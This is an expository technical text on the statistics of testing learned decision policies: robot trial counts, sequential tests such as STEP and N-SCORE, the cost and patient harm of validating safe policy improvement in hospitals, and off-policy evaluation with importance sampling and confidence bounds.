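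Given the numbers in the table, one option is to measure frequent, milder events instead. By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes, none of them fatal. At the human rate, one would expect 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of safety. The 11 crashes were enough for a rough comparison with human drivers. But crashes are a good substitute for deaths only if the policy changes the rates of mild and severe events in the same proportion. It might not, because a car could avoid many minor collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed.

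### Trial counts in robotics

Robot laboratories run live trials routinely, and most of these endanger nobody, but the number of trials per policy is still small. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies test a policy 20 to 40 times on real hardware, and that comparisons typically rest on 20 to 30 trials, too few for statistically significant conclusions. The burden is mostly labour, because somebody has to reset the scene and often record the outcome by hand. Simulated trials can replace some of the real ones, and Badithela and colleagues used them to reduce the number of real trials by 20–25%.

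Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) ran ten episodes per task in *RoboLab*, a simulated benchmark of 120 household tasks. They report a 95% confidence interval of about ±30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and ±19 points when it is near 90%. With 100 trials, the same calculation gives about ±10 and ±6 points. This calculation is approximate, and it is inaccurate with only ten trials when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. A policy that succeeds nine times out of ten has an exact interval from about 55% to almost 100%, so its true rate could be 35 points below the observed one. Yang and colleagues therefore pool their results across all tasks, which narrows the interval but gives little information about any single task.

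With 25 trials per policy, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true success rates are about 37 percentage points apart, for example 32% and 69%. Showing that the new policy is no worse (non-inferiority) is no easier. If both policies succeed 80% of the time, 25 trials per policy can usually rule out only a loss of 32 points or more.

### Stopping early

The sample-size formula requires the true difference, which nobody knows before testing. If an experimenter plans for a small difference and the real one is large, most of the trials are unnecessary. The obvious solution is to look at the results as they arrive and stop when they become significant.

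Checking the results repeatedly with an ordinary test produces too many false alarms. Each check is another chance for a lucky streak to cross the threshold, and the experimenter stops at the first crossing. When two policies are equally good, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 14% of the time with five evenly spaced checks, and about 25% with 20. Someone who keeps testing without limit will eventually find a "significant" difference. In simulations reported in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) found that a standard test for comparing two success rates exceeded its error limit when they applied it after every trial.

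Sequential tests avoid this by using thresholds that account for every look at the data. STEP, the test that Snyder and colleagues propose, divides the permitted error among the trials in advance. With a maximum of 50 trials per policy and an error limit of 5%, each step may add 0.1% to the probability of a false alarm. For each step, a computer lists the combinations of success totals that justify stopping. It includes as many as it can while keeping the accumulated probability of a false alarm within the error permitted up to that step, whatever success rate the two policies share. At each step, the experimenter runs one trial of each policy, checks the totals against the list, and either stops or continues. If the test reaches the maximum number of trials without a decision, the result is "undecided".

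The following results come from real robot arms, with an error limit of 5%. The last column shows the result of applying the fixed-size formula above to the observed success rates.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available per policy | Trials per policy until STEP stopped | Fixed-size formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 | 20 |
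| Cleaning a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 | 11 |
| Placing a carrot on a plate, with distracting objects more and less often | 59% and 68% | 100 | Undecided | 450 |
| Placing a carrot on a plate, with the Octo and OpenVLA policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided | 490 |

Large differences took few trials to detect, and the experimenter did not have to know in advance that they were large. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the two undecided comparisons would need a budget of 500 trials per policy, which agrees with the formula. They stress that an undecided result does not mean the policies are equally good.

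The conclusions from these trials also depend on the choice of test conditions. For the towel, the researchers used five starting arrangements ten times each. The comparison is convincing for those five arrangements, but they are a small sample of the ways a towel can lie on a table.

Partial credit can settle a comparison sooner than a plain record of success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test called N-SCORE for any score between 0 and 1. It works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The experimenter starts with a stake of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

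1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and the old policy, and ξ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet, chosen before the outcome is known. With ξ = 0.5, a success for the new policy alone multiplies the stake by 1.5, a success for the old policy alone halves it, and equal scores leave it unchanged. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the probability that it ever reaches 20 to one in 20. An experimenter who stops when the stake reaches 20 therefore has an error rate of at most 5%, however often they look. Eight successes for the new policy alone, without one for the old policy alone, would be enough.

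(The paper's theorem is worded as if it limited the probability that the new policy is no better once the test has declared it better. What Ville's inequality limits is the probability of declaring it better when it is not.)

N-SCORE tests for superiority, but adding ζ to the difference in scores makes the same argument work for non-inferiority. When the new policy is worse by ζ or more, the stake again does not grow on average.

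*Beyond Binary Success* applies the tests to 500 existing real robot trials, with two policies, five tasks and 50 trials per policy and task. One policy had been pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned, and the other had learned each task from scratch. With trials scored only as success or failure, STEP would have needed 376 trials, 25% fewer than the full set. All of that reduction came from two easy comparisons, and the other three were still undecided after 50 trials per policy. With partial credit for completed subtasks, N-SCORE would have needed 286 trials, 43% fewer than the full set, and would have decided four of the five comparisons.

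Partial credit also changes what the trials measure, from how often a policy finishes a task to how far it gets on average. In RoboLab, the best policy completed 13.5% of the complex tasks but had an average score of 0.44 on them. A policy can improve its score without finishing more tasks, so a user who cares about finished tasks still has to set ζ in terms of the success rate.

The percentage of trials saved by stopping early depends heavily on how many were planned. In simulated comparisons with differences of ten points or more, Snyder and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 trials per policy, and STEP stopped after 95 on average. That saves more than 90%, but few people would have planned 1,000 trials for differences that large.

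It is fairer to compare a sequential test with a fixed-size test planned for the right difference. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, needs the fewest observations on average to choose between two exactly specified hypotheses. For success rates of 80% and 82%, it would stop after an average of roughly 3,800 patients per group, while the fixed-size test needs 6,000. If the new policy were no better than the old one, the average would be about 2,200. Some studies would run well past 6,000, and practical tests would do somewhat worse because the true rates are unknown. Sequential testing can reduce the average number of patients by a third or more in this example, but it still needs thousands.

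Four policies make six pairs to compare, and dividing a 5% error limit equally among them leaves 0.83% for each. On crowd-sourced trials of four real robot policies, N-SCORE needed 1,419 trials to separate them all. *AnyRank* (2026) describes this equal division as inefficient and instead reallocates the error limit among the comparisons.

Stopping a test early makes rare harm harder to detect. Twenty trials of the new policy may be enough to show which policy succeeds more often, but even if none of them caused severe damage, the true rate of such damage could be as high as 14%. If a policy could seriously hurt someone, its test therefore needs a minimum number of trials based on that harm, regardless of the average result. Tests stopped early also tend to exaggerate the difference between the policies, because a lucky streak makes stopping more likely.

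### A learned policy in a medical trial

Health messaging is one of the few areas of medicine where testing a learned policy on patients carries little risk. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports REINFORCE, a randomised trial in 60 diabetes patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. A reinforcement learning program sent one group text messages and adapted their content to how each patient responded, while the other group received no messages. Electronic pill bottles measured how regularly both groups took their medication.

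Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with the program (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). The interval lies above zero, so the program was better than sending nothing, though possibly by very little. Among patients with moderately raised blood sugar, the improvement was 36.6 points, so the other patients must have benefited much less. If the moderate group made up more than about 37% of the patients, the average effect on the others would have been negative. However, subgroup results from such a small trial are weak evidence.

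The trial cannot show whether the learning helped, because ordinary reminders might have raised adherence just as much. Testing this would require a third group that received messages without personalisation. It would probably also require many more patients, because the difference between two kinds of message is likely to be smaller than the difference between messages and none. If the two groups in REINFORCE were equal in size, the width of the confidence interval implies that adherence varied between patients with a standard deviation of about 25 points. Detecting a further five-point gain from personalisation would then take about 400 patients per group.

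The result also applies to the program as it ran, including the period when it was still learning how patients responded. An SPI method would produce a fixed policy from old records, and a trial could test that policy without further changes. We would learn a good deal about the policy from such a trial, but it would test the method only once, and one success rules out only failure rates above 95%. A failure would be more informative, since a method that keeps to δ = 5% returns a policy that bad for at most one in 20 datasets.

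## What would the full test cost on a real system, and whom could it harm?

To test an SPI method on a real ward as researchers do in simulation, doctors would need new records and new live trials for every run. A large hospital network would take about a century to complete 299 runs, which can be enough to show a failure rate below 1%. Most of that time would go into measuring the policies, which is also the step that puts patients at risk.

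### The budget

A test of 100,000 runs needs a million trajectories if each dataset contains 10, and 200 million if each contains 2,000. Collecting them exposes patients to no new risk, because the baseline is the treatment they would have received anyway. But if each dataset takes a month to collect, 299 runs in sequence take about 25 years, and 100,000 take more than 8,000 years.

The measurement needs more patients than the records do. Suppose again that 80% of patients recover under the baseline, and that a policy counts as a failure if fewer than 78% recover under it. The records from all the runs together show the baseline's recovery rate very precisely, so only the new policies need measuring. For a single policy, about 3,000 patients would do. But a policy exactly as good as the baseline still has a 0.3% chance of scoring below 78% with 3,000 patients, and over 299 runs there is a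 60% chance that this happens at least once. A perfect method would then probably fail a test that allows no failures. With 6,000 patients per policy, the chance of such a false failure anywhere in the 299 runs drops to 1.6%. (A policy that is only just below 78% would still escape detection almost half the time.)

The following table uses 2,000 patients per dataset and 6,000 per measurement, and assumes that the network treats 2,000 suitable patients a month.

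| Runs | Patients in the datasets | Patients treated under new policies | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 118,000 | 354,000 | 20 years |
| 299 | 598,000 | 1.8 million | 100 years |
| 2,740 | 5.5 million | 16.4 million | 910 years |
| 100,000 | 200 million | 600 million | 33,000 years |

Running the test in many hospitals at once would shorten it, but hospitals differ in their patients and practices. The result would be an average across hospitals, which could hide a hospital where the method always fails.

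The same test is feasible on a busy website. Thomas's advertising example used 100,000 trajectories for the records and 2 million to measure the policy, so 299 runs would need about 630 million trajectories. A site with 10 million visitors a day could finish in about two months.

### Who bears the failures

It takes 2,740 runs to tell a failure rate of 4% from one of 5%. In that many runs, a method that fails 4% of the time would return about 110 policies that are worse than the baseline by more than the tolerated loss. If each of these policies were used on 6,000 patients, 660,000 people would be treated under them. If 75% of those people recovered instead of 80%, 33,000 more treatments would fail.

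The other 2,630 policies might do good. If each raised the recovery rate by two percentage points, about 316,000 more patients would recover, so the test as a whole would help far more people than it harmed. But the patients who received a bad policy would gain nothing from the good ones.

Doctors could reduce the harm by stopping a policy once it is clearly worse. A five-point loss would usually show after about a thousand patients, and stopping then would cut the additional failures from 33,000 to roughly 5,500. A test that allows no failures also limits the harm because it ends at the first bad policy it detects, while the 2,740-run test has to continue through more than 100. Measuring the worst 1% of 100,000 runs is the most harmful design because it requires deploying the 1,000 worst policies long enough to find out how bad they are.

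What harm a failure does, and to whom, depends on the application. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. A bad update to a recommender system loses revenue, while a bad insulin dose can push a patient's blood glucose to a fatal level.

| Application | Cost of a bad policy | Who bears it | Can it be made good? |
|---|---|---|---|
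| Website advertising | Lost clicks | The company and its advertisers | Yes, with money |
| Product recommendations | Lost sales, irrelevant suggestions | The company and its users | Mostly |
| Laboratory robots | Broken equipment, staff time | The laboratory | Yes, if nobody is nearby |
| Insulin dosing | Dangerously high or low blood glucose | The patient | Often not |
| Automated driving | Collisions | Passengers and other road users | Often not |

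On the website, an advertising policy that lowers the click rate from 4.3 to 3.9 per thousand visits loses 800 clicks over 2 million visits. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per click, 110 such policies would cost $88,000, and the company that ordered the test would bear most of that loss. In medicine, the hospital or the developer decides on the test, but patients are the ones harmed when a policy fails. Patients can at least refuse to take part, but other drivers and pedestrians cannot opt out of a test on public roads.

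### One history, late results and changing conditions

A simulator can return to the same starting point 100,000 times, but a real system can't. Each run changes the conditions for the next, so the runs are not independent repetitions of one experiment. For example, if one policy prescribes a certain antibiotic more often, bacteria in the ward may become resistant to it, and every later policy will then be tested where that drug works less well.

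Chandak and colleagues, who also had to work with a single history, use the wild bootstrap to make artificial variations of it. They estimate how well a policy would have performed in each past episode and fit a smooth curve to these estimates. For each episode, they then flip a coin to decide whether to keep the estimate's difference from the curve or reverse its sign, which produces a slightly different history. They repeat this 500 times in each safety test and use the spread of the results to judge how uncertain a forecast is. This gives a confidence interval for one policy, but the interval's coverage is guaranteed only as the number of episodes grows without limit. The technique also can't show what the method would have done after an epidemic that never occurred.

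Late outcomes make it hard to stop a bad policy in time. If doctors learn only after a year whether a treatment worked, the network in the table will admit another 24,000 patients while they wait, enough for three complete runs. All 6,000 patients assigned to a bad policy would begin treatment before doctors saw its first result. The network could wait for each run's results before starting the next, but 299 runs would then take about 400 years instead of 100.

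Over such periods, drugs, equipment and patients change, so a fall in the recovery rate might have nothing to do with the policy. To separate the policy's effect from these changes, the hospitals would have to treat a second group under the baseline at the same time. Keeping the same precision would take 12,000 patients in each group, or 24,000 per run, four times as many as before.

Drift also affects whether the method itself is safe. Chandak and colleagues tested three algorithms on a simulated recommender system in which a user's interests changed with the seasons. The first compared policies by their average performance over past episodes, as earlier methods do, which assumes that nothing changes. The second, their own method SPIN, forecasts the performance of both the new and the existing policy, and updates only if the lower bound for the new one is above the upper bound for the old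 one. Both had a target failure rate of at most 5%. The third was SPIN without the safety test, so it had no such limit.

| Speed of change | Failure rate, assuming no change | SPIN | SPIN without the safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 38.6% |

The method that assumed no change was perfectly safe when nothing changed, but when conditions did change, it failed up to four times as often as its guarantee allowed. It failed most often at the slowest speed of change. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast changes make the performance estimates so variable that the method rarely reaches the confidence it needs to make an update, whereas slow changes let it reach that confidence with estimates that are wrong. A hospital might dismiss such a slow drift as harmless.

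SPIN was much safer but slightly exceeded its own limit at the two higher speeds. The excess is probably real, because the experiment ran ten trials on each of 1,000 combinations of settings, and with that many trials chance would move a rate of 5% by less than half a percentage point.

No method can allow for arbitrary change. Chandak and colleagues first tried to limit how fast the environment itself may change. If the transition probabilities shift by at most ε_P from one episode to the next (in L1 distance), the expected rewards by at most ε_R, and no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, then a policy's performance changes by at most

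γ·R_max·ε_P / (1−γ)² + ε_R / (1−γ)

per episode. With γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and constant rewards, a tiny shift of 0.001 allows a change of 0.38 per episode. Returns in such an environment lie between −20 and 20, so after little more than 100 episodes the bound excludes nothing. The paper calls the bound tight, but its example sets γ to zero, which removes the first and larger term.

So they assumed instead that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, which excludes sudden breaks such as the arrival of a new drug. They also limited the method to changes that past actions did not cause, so it would not cover resistance that a hospital's own prescriptions produced.

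### Counting failures without seeing them

The full test has to classify every policy as a success or a failure, but on a real system we can observe only the returns of individual episodes, not a policy's performance.

Chandak and colleagues met this problem even in a simulation. Their second test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Each episode is one day of a virtual patient's life in one-minute steps, and the policy sets two numbers in a standard formula for the insulin dose before a meal. The researchers created drift by moving the patient's characteristics, such as insulin sensitivity, back and forth between two known configurations. The simulator's equations are too complicated to give a policy's exact performance, so the researchers could not simply count how often the algorithm chose a worse policy than the doctor's initial prescription.

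Comparing single returns would not have worked either. Even when the algorithm keeps the original prescription, the patient will have some worse-than-average days, and these would look like failures. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs (Supplementary Material)* instead uses a proxy. Keeping the original policy can never be a failure, so the failure rate equals the probability that the algorithm chooses a new policy, multiplied by the probability that a new policy is worse. For each episode, the paper averages the returns from all trials in which the algorithm chose a new policy, compares this with the average return of the original policy, and weights the result by how often the algorithm chose a new policy.

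The proxy removes the false alarms, but it can miss bad policies because it averages them with good ones. Suppose the algorithm chooses a new policy in 300 of 1,000 trials, and that 270 of these policies are one point better than the original and 30 are five points worse. The true failure rate is 3%, but the new policies are on average 0.4 points better than the original, so the proxy, taken literally, counts no failures. If the 30 bad policies are ten points worse instead, the average falls just below the original and the proxy counts all 300 as failures, a rate of 30%.

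By this measure, SPIN and the method that assumed no change improved the diabetes treatment by similar amounts, but only SPIN was safe. The other method sometimes found better policies than SPIN but lost those gains by also deploying worse ones. The simulator was slow, so the result comes from only one trial for each of 1,000 settings at each speed of change. A hospital could not calculate even this proxy for its own patients, because it would need to average over many parallel histories.

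*SNPL* (2025) reports a case study with data from a large consumer technology company. It gives error rates over 300 simulations, but the true effects were known only for the synthetic data. It uses estimates for the company's data, so an error in them could make a failure count as a success, or the reverse.

### Live tests since 2024

A limited search of research papers since 2024 found no report of an SPI method being run on a live system and its results measured there. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

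*CSPI-MT* (Kallus, 2024) proposes a method for policies that act when a measurement passes a cutoff, such as treating everyone above a certain blood pressure. The method tests several cutoffs against the baseline at once. The evidence that it controls the rate of harmful updates comes from synthetic and existing datasets.

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) apply high-confidence policy improvement to driving in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*. Their planner adopts a new policy only if a lower bound on its performance exceeds the estimated performance of the current one, and a rule-based policy takes over whenever it is better than the learned policy. They report returns 44.7% higher than those of a standard learning method when another vehicle cuts in, and 108.2% higher in emergency braking. These are average gains and do not show how often an update made the driving worse. The planner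 also learns by trial and error in its environment, not only from existing records.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) did train a policy on real hardware. A small computer balanced a pole on a moving cart while a remote workstation periodically updated the policy. The system combined the learned policy with a cautious one known to be safe, and relied less on the cautious one as learning progressed. Here too the policy learned by acting, and a failed attempt would have endangered little more than the cart.

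### Would a proof make the test unnecessary?

Supporters of provably safe methods can object that the full test is unnecessary. A theorem covers every dataset the baseline could produce, including those no experiment would generate. A hospital also deploys only one policy, so the failures of thousands of hypothetical others seem irrelevant to its patients.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) takes this approach further with Dejavu, a method that trains candidate policies in a simulator and tests each one before it acts in the real world. The test estimates the candidate's expected cost, such as the number of dangerous events, using only reweighted real trajectories from the policy already in service. A candidate enters service once an upper confidence bound on that cost falls below a fixed limit, whereas the SPI criterion compares the new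 policy with the baseline. If the simulator is poor, the test needs more real data, but the guarantee is no weaker.

Dejavu also limits how much the risk of deploying an unsafe policy can build up over repeated updates. Tangri and Calliess fix the total probability of this happening during the system's lifetime and divide it among the tests. In the simplest version, the first test receives half the total, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, and these shares never add up to more than the total. With a total of 5%, the allowed error probabilities for the first three tests are 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. The full method needs less data because it reuses records after a candidate is rejected and passes the error allowance of successful tests on to later ones.

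Such a proof is only as good as its assumptions, and a real system can violate them without any sign in the calculations. Both SPIBB's theorem and Dejavu's assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Suppose a recorded state covers equal numbers of mild and severe cases, which doctors can tell apart at the bedside but the records do not distinguish. (The figures are invented.)

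| | Mild cases | Severe cases | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 80% | 40% | 44% |
| Recovery without it | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| Share of patients given the drug | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by ten points in both groups, but doctors gave it mostly to severe cases, so in the records it appears to lower the chance by 22 points. A provably safe method would stop using the drug and predict that recovery will rise from 55% to 66%, when it would actually fall to 50%. More records would only increase the method's confidence in the wrong prediction, while a live trial would reveal the error.

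The theorems also assume that the environment stays the same, and the recommender experiment showed what can happen when it changes. They require the baseline's true action probabilities, which a computer can log but a hospital has to estimate from its doctors' past decisions. Chandak and colleagues warn that using estimates may introduce bias and lead to more failures than the guarantee allows. SPIBB also needs adequate counts, and at the thresholds people use, its theorem permits losses larger than any policy could cause. No theorem covers these methods when they use neural networks, as Nadjahi and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

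Dejavu has no count threshold, but it assumes a known maximum for the weights it puts on recorded trajectories. If a candidate chooses each of 20 recorded actions 1.2 times as often as the current policy does, the weight is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. The method cuts off weights above the maximum, which makes a candidate look safer than it is. Users can at least check this assumption, because the weights should average 1 and a lower average after the cut shows that the method has discarded some of the weight.

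*InvEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to write rules for managing a company's inventory, expresses one such assumption as a number. It compares a new rule with the existing one by replaying past data, and adds a safety margin for possible mismatch between the replay and actual use. If the mismatch stays within the margin, a rule that passes is, with high probability, no worse than the old one. Someone still has to choose the margin, and the replay can't show whether it is wide enough.

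The objection does hold where people can make the assumptions true by design. A company can have its website choose advertisements with known probabilities, log every choice, keep episodes short and repeat the test before conditions change much. If the guaranteed limit on the loss is also small enough to be useful, the company learns more from the proof than it would from 100,000 simulated runs.

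The full test would also do little for a hospital with one policy to judge, because a century of testing other policies would reveal almost nothing about that one. The theorem has the same limitation, since its probability also describes the method over many possible datasets. The failure rate matters most to a developer who supplies the method to many users. If 200 hospitals each use the method once and it fails 5% of the time, about ten of them will receive a policy worse than their doctors' own. A developer who measured the outcome at every hospital would have the equivalent of 200 runs, though each in a different environment.

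## Can recorded data stand in for a live test?

When live tests would take a century, a hospital can sometimes use its old records to estimate how a new policy would perform before any doctor uses it. This is called off-policy evaluation. It works well when each patient needs only one or two decisions and the hospital knows the probability of every recorded choice. With 20 decisions per patient, even a million records can be too few to judge a single policy.

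Off-policy evaluation uses recorded data in place of live trials of one policy. Researchers still have to repeat the whole procedure on many datasets to find out how often a method that relies on this evaluation goes wrong. They get those datasets from simulation or by resampling a large real experiment.

### Reweighting the records

The usual technique, importance sampling, gives each recorded trajectory a weight that depends on how much likelier the new policy was to produce it than the baseline. Suppose 200 patients were in much the same state, and a new policy would give vasopressors to more of them than the doctors did. (The figures are invented.)

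| Treatment | Patients | Recovered | Doctors' probability | New policy's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 120 | 72 | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Vasopressors | 50 | 40 | 25% | 60% | 2.4 |
| Neither | 30 | 15 | 15% | 10% | 0.67 |

Under the doctors' policy, 127 of the 200 patients recovered, or 63.5%. Each patient's weight is the new policy's probability divided by the doctors'. The weights of the patients who recovered add up to 36 + 96 + 10 = 142, so the estimated recovery rate under the new policy is 142/200, or 71%.

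When an episode contains several decisions, its weight is the product of their ratios. The probability of a trajectory also depends on how the patient responds to each treatment, but a given treatment has the same effect whichever policy chose it, so the response probabilities cancel. Importance sampling therefore needs no model of the patient. Its estimates are also unbiased, meaning right on average over many datasets, provided the baseline sometimes takes every action the new policy might take.

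### The horizon problem

Suppose that at each step the new policy always takes an action that the baseline takes half the time. Each recorded decision that matches the new policy doubles the trajectory's weight, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero. Over 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) matches throughout, and its weight is about a million.

With a million recorded trajectories, there is a 39% chance that none match the new policy, in which case the estimate is zero. If the new policy's true performance is 0.6 and one matching trajectory has that return, the estimate is 0.63. With two such trajectories, it is 1.26, an impossible value if returns cannot exceed 1. The estimates would average to the correct value over many datasets, but a hospital has only one dataset.

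The problem is less severe when the policies differ less. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, by Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), explains a common measure of the loss, the effective sample size. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. This is roughly the number of live trials the records can replace, so the average squared weight is about the number of records needed to replace one live trial. In the next table, the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy prefers one of them.

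| New policy's probability for its preferred action | Records per live trial, 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 51 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 87 | 4.9 billion |
| 100% | 32 | 1.05 million | 10³⁰ |

In the first row, half the recorded actions have a weight of 1.2 and the other half 0.8. Their squares average 1.04, and the other entries come from multiplying such averages over the steps. Growth is exponential in every row, although it starts slowly when the policies are similar.

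A cleverer formula can't always avoid this. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. It applies when nobody assumes that different histories can lead to the same state, so that each patient's full history counts as a state of its own. In simplified notation, the variance per trajectory is at least

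Σ E[ w² · Var(V) ],

where the sum runs over the steps, w is the weight accumulated before a step, and Var(V) measures how uncertain the value of the next state is at that point. If recovery is a coin toss even after 20 matching decisions, the last term alone is 2²⁰ × 0.25, or about 262,000. Estimating the recovery rate with a standard error of two percentage points would then take at least 655 million records, compared with 625 live trials.

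The limit is lower if different histories can lead to the same state. SPIBB and the other methods that count samples in a table of states assume this, so they can combine pieces of different patients' histories. The description of the state then limits how accurate the estimate can be.

Two common variants of importance sampling reduce the variance somewhat. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point, which helps when rewards arrive early but not when the only outcome comes at the end. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. Its estimate always lies within the range of the observed returns, but is biased towards the baseline's performance when data are scarce. With a single trajectory, for example, the estimate is that trajectory's return.

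### From an estimate to a lower bound

A hospital that wants assurance needs a lower confidence bound as well as an estimate. Such a bound is difficult to get because weighted returns have a very lopsided distribution. In one of Thomas's gridworld examples, 357,160 of 500,000 weighted returns fell into the lowest bar of the histogram. The average depends heavily on a few large values, which a small dataset may not contain.

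Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, compared three ways to compute such a bound. The exact one uses a concentration inequality. It scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and replaces every weighted return above some cap c with c itself. This can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With Y for the average of the capped values, s for their standard deviation and n for the number of trajectories, the bound is

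Y − s·√( 2·ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c·ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) ).

The method sets aside a twentieth of the data to choose the cap, c. A higher cap keeps more of the large weighted returns but increases the last term in the bound. With 700 trajectories, a cap of 10 and δ = 0.05, that term alone lowers the bound by 0.12.

A second method, Student's t-test, assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed. In large samples, its bound is 1.645 standard errors below the average, while the exact bound is at least 2.72 standard errors below. The exact method therefore needs about 2.7 times as much data for the same margin, even without the extra term for the cap.

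The bootstrap instead uses the data to estimate how much the average varies. A computer draws from the recorded trajectories at random, allowing repeats, until it has a new dataset of the same size, then calculates the average. It does this 2,000 times, and the value that 5% of the averages fall below serves as a 95% lower bound. Thomas and colleagues used a version that also corrects for lopsided distributions.

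They tested all three methods 100,000 times on samples from a lopsided distribution with a known mean. A 95% bound may be above the true mean 5% of the time, but the exact bound never was. The t-test was also too cautious with small samples, but its error rate approached 5% as they grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5% throughout. In a similar experiment with a million repetitions and some even smaller samples, Thomas found that the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

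This test was fairly easy because it used a gamma distribution whose average squared value is only 1.5 times the square of its mean. The same ratio is about a million for the weights in the 20-step example.

### High-confidence policy improvement

A lower bound for one policy chosen in advance isn't enough for an SPI method, because the method searches through many policies. The more policies it tests, the more likely a bad one is to pass by luck.

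High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), the method that Thomas and colleagues built on these bounds, avoids this by splitting the data. It searches for a candidate policy in one fifth of the trajectories and tests it once on the other four fifths. If the candidate's lower bound on performance reaches the required level, HCPI returns it. Otherwise it returns no policy, and the baseline stays in use.

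For each policy, HCPI uses the small part of the data to predict the lower bound that the large part will give. Among the policies predicted to pass the test, it chooses the one with the highest estimated performance. This can still go wrong with little data, because a search through many policies finds some that only seem excellent.

HCPI can therefore restrict the search to mixtures of the baseline and a new policy. In an equal mixture, an action that the baseline takes 40% of the time has a probability between 20% and 70%. HCPI chooses the proportions with a form of cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the small part and checking the result on the rest. Mixtures also keep the weights smaller. In the table above, the middle row is an equal mixture of the baseline and the policy in the last row.

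Thomas and colleagues tested HCPI on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. They aimed for 95% confidence and averaged over 100 runs. With the exact bound, HCPI never changed the policy when given 50 trajectories. It could improve the policy with 900, or with 400 when cross-validation limited the search. With the bootstrap, 50 trajectories were enough. The t-test needed more data than the bootstrap but less than the exact bound. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions found an optimal policy.

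In another experiment, the method ran repeatedly, and each accepted policy collected the data for the next update. With 200 trajectories, the t-test and bootstrap versions reached a performance of 0.70 to 0.86, compared with about 0.6 from a single update, because better policies produced more informative data. But this involves live trials of every accepted policy. The recommended version also reuses old test data, which have already influenced later candidates, so its strict guarantee holds only until the first change of policy.

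The method rarely accepted a policy that was worse than required. It did so in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never in a small gridworld or in an advertising simulation built from a large company's data, though the advertising result comes from only ten runs. Error rates can also be low simply because the search proposes few bad policies, whether or not the test is good at rejecting them.

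Even a safety test that accepts everything looks safe when every candidate policy is good, so a safety test also needs to be tried on bad candidates. Jiang and Li did this in an experiment on Mountain Car. They chose policies by their estimated performance minus a safety margin. At first, the best results came with no margin, because nearly all the candidates were better than the baseline. They then made the search look for the worst policies instead of the best, and a smaller margin led to more bad choices.

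Another weakness is that the target a candidate had to reach in these experiments was itself an estimate of the baseline's performance. HCPI does not allow for the error in that estimate, as Cho, Kallus and colleagues point out in their paper on CSPI-MT, a method for policies with a cutoff. If the baseline's true performance is 0.70 but the estimate from the records is 0.68, a policy with a true performance of 0.69 can correctly pass the test and still be worse than the baseline.

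### Is an approximate bound good enough?

*Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) states that the bootstrap can need an order of magnitude less data than exact bounds. The Mountain Car results are consistent with this, since the bootstrap needed 50 trajectories and exact bounds needed 400 or 900.

In exchange, the user loses the strict guarantee. If its assumptions hold, an exact bound keeps the error rate at or below δ for any number of trajectories, whereas a bootstrap bound's error rate only approaches δ as the data grow, and nobody can say how far off it is for a particular dataset. Thomas and colleagues call methods with such bounds "semi-safe". In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, every method's error rate could exceed the permitted 5% when the dataset had only two trajectories.

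Thomas and colleagues defend approximate bounds because the exact ones also depend on a false assumption whenever the environment changes over time or otherwise doesn't fit the model. Assuming a normal distribution may then be the smaller error. They add that medical researchers already rely on the bootstrap when a mistake could have serious consequences. This is a good argument for large datasets and short episodes, where the approximation is accurate. It is weaker for long episodes, because the bootstrap only resamples trajectories already in the dataset. If none of those has a large weight, no resampled dataset will contain one that does.

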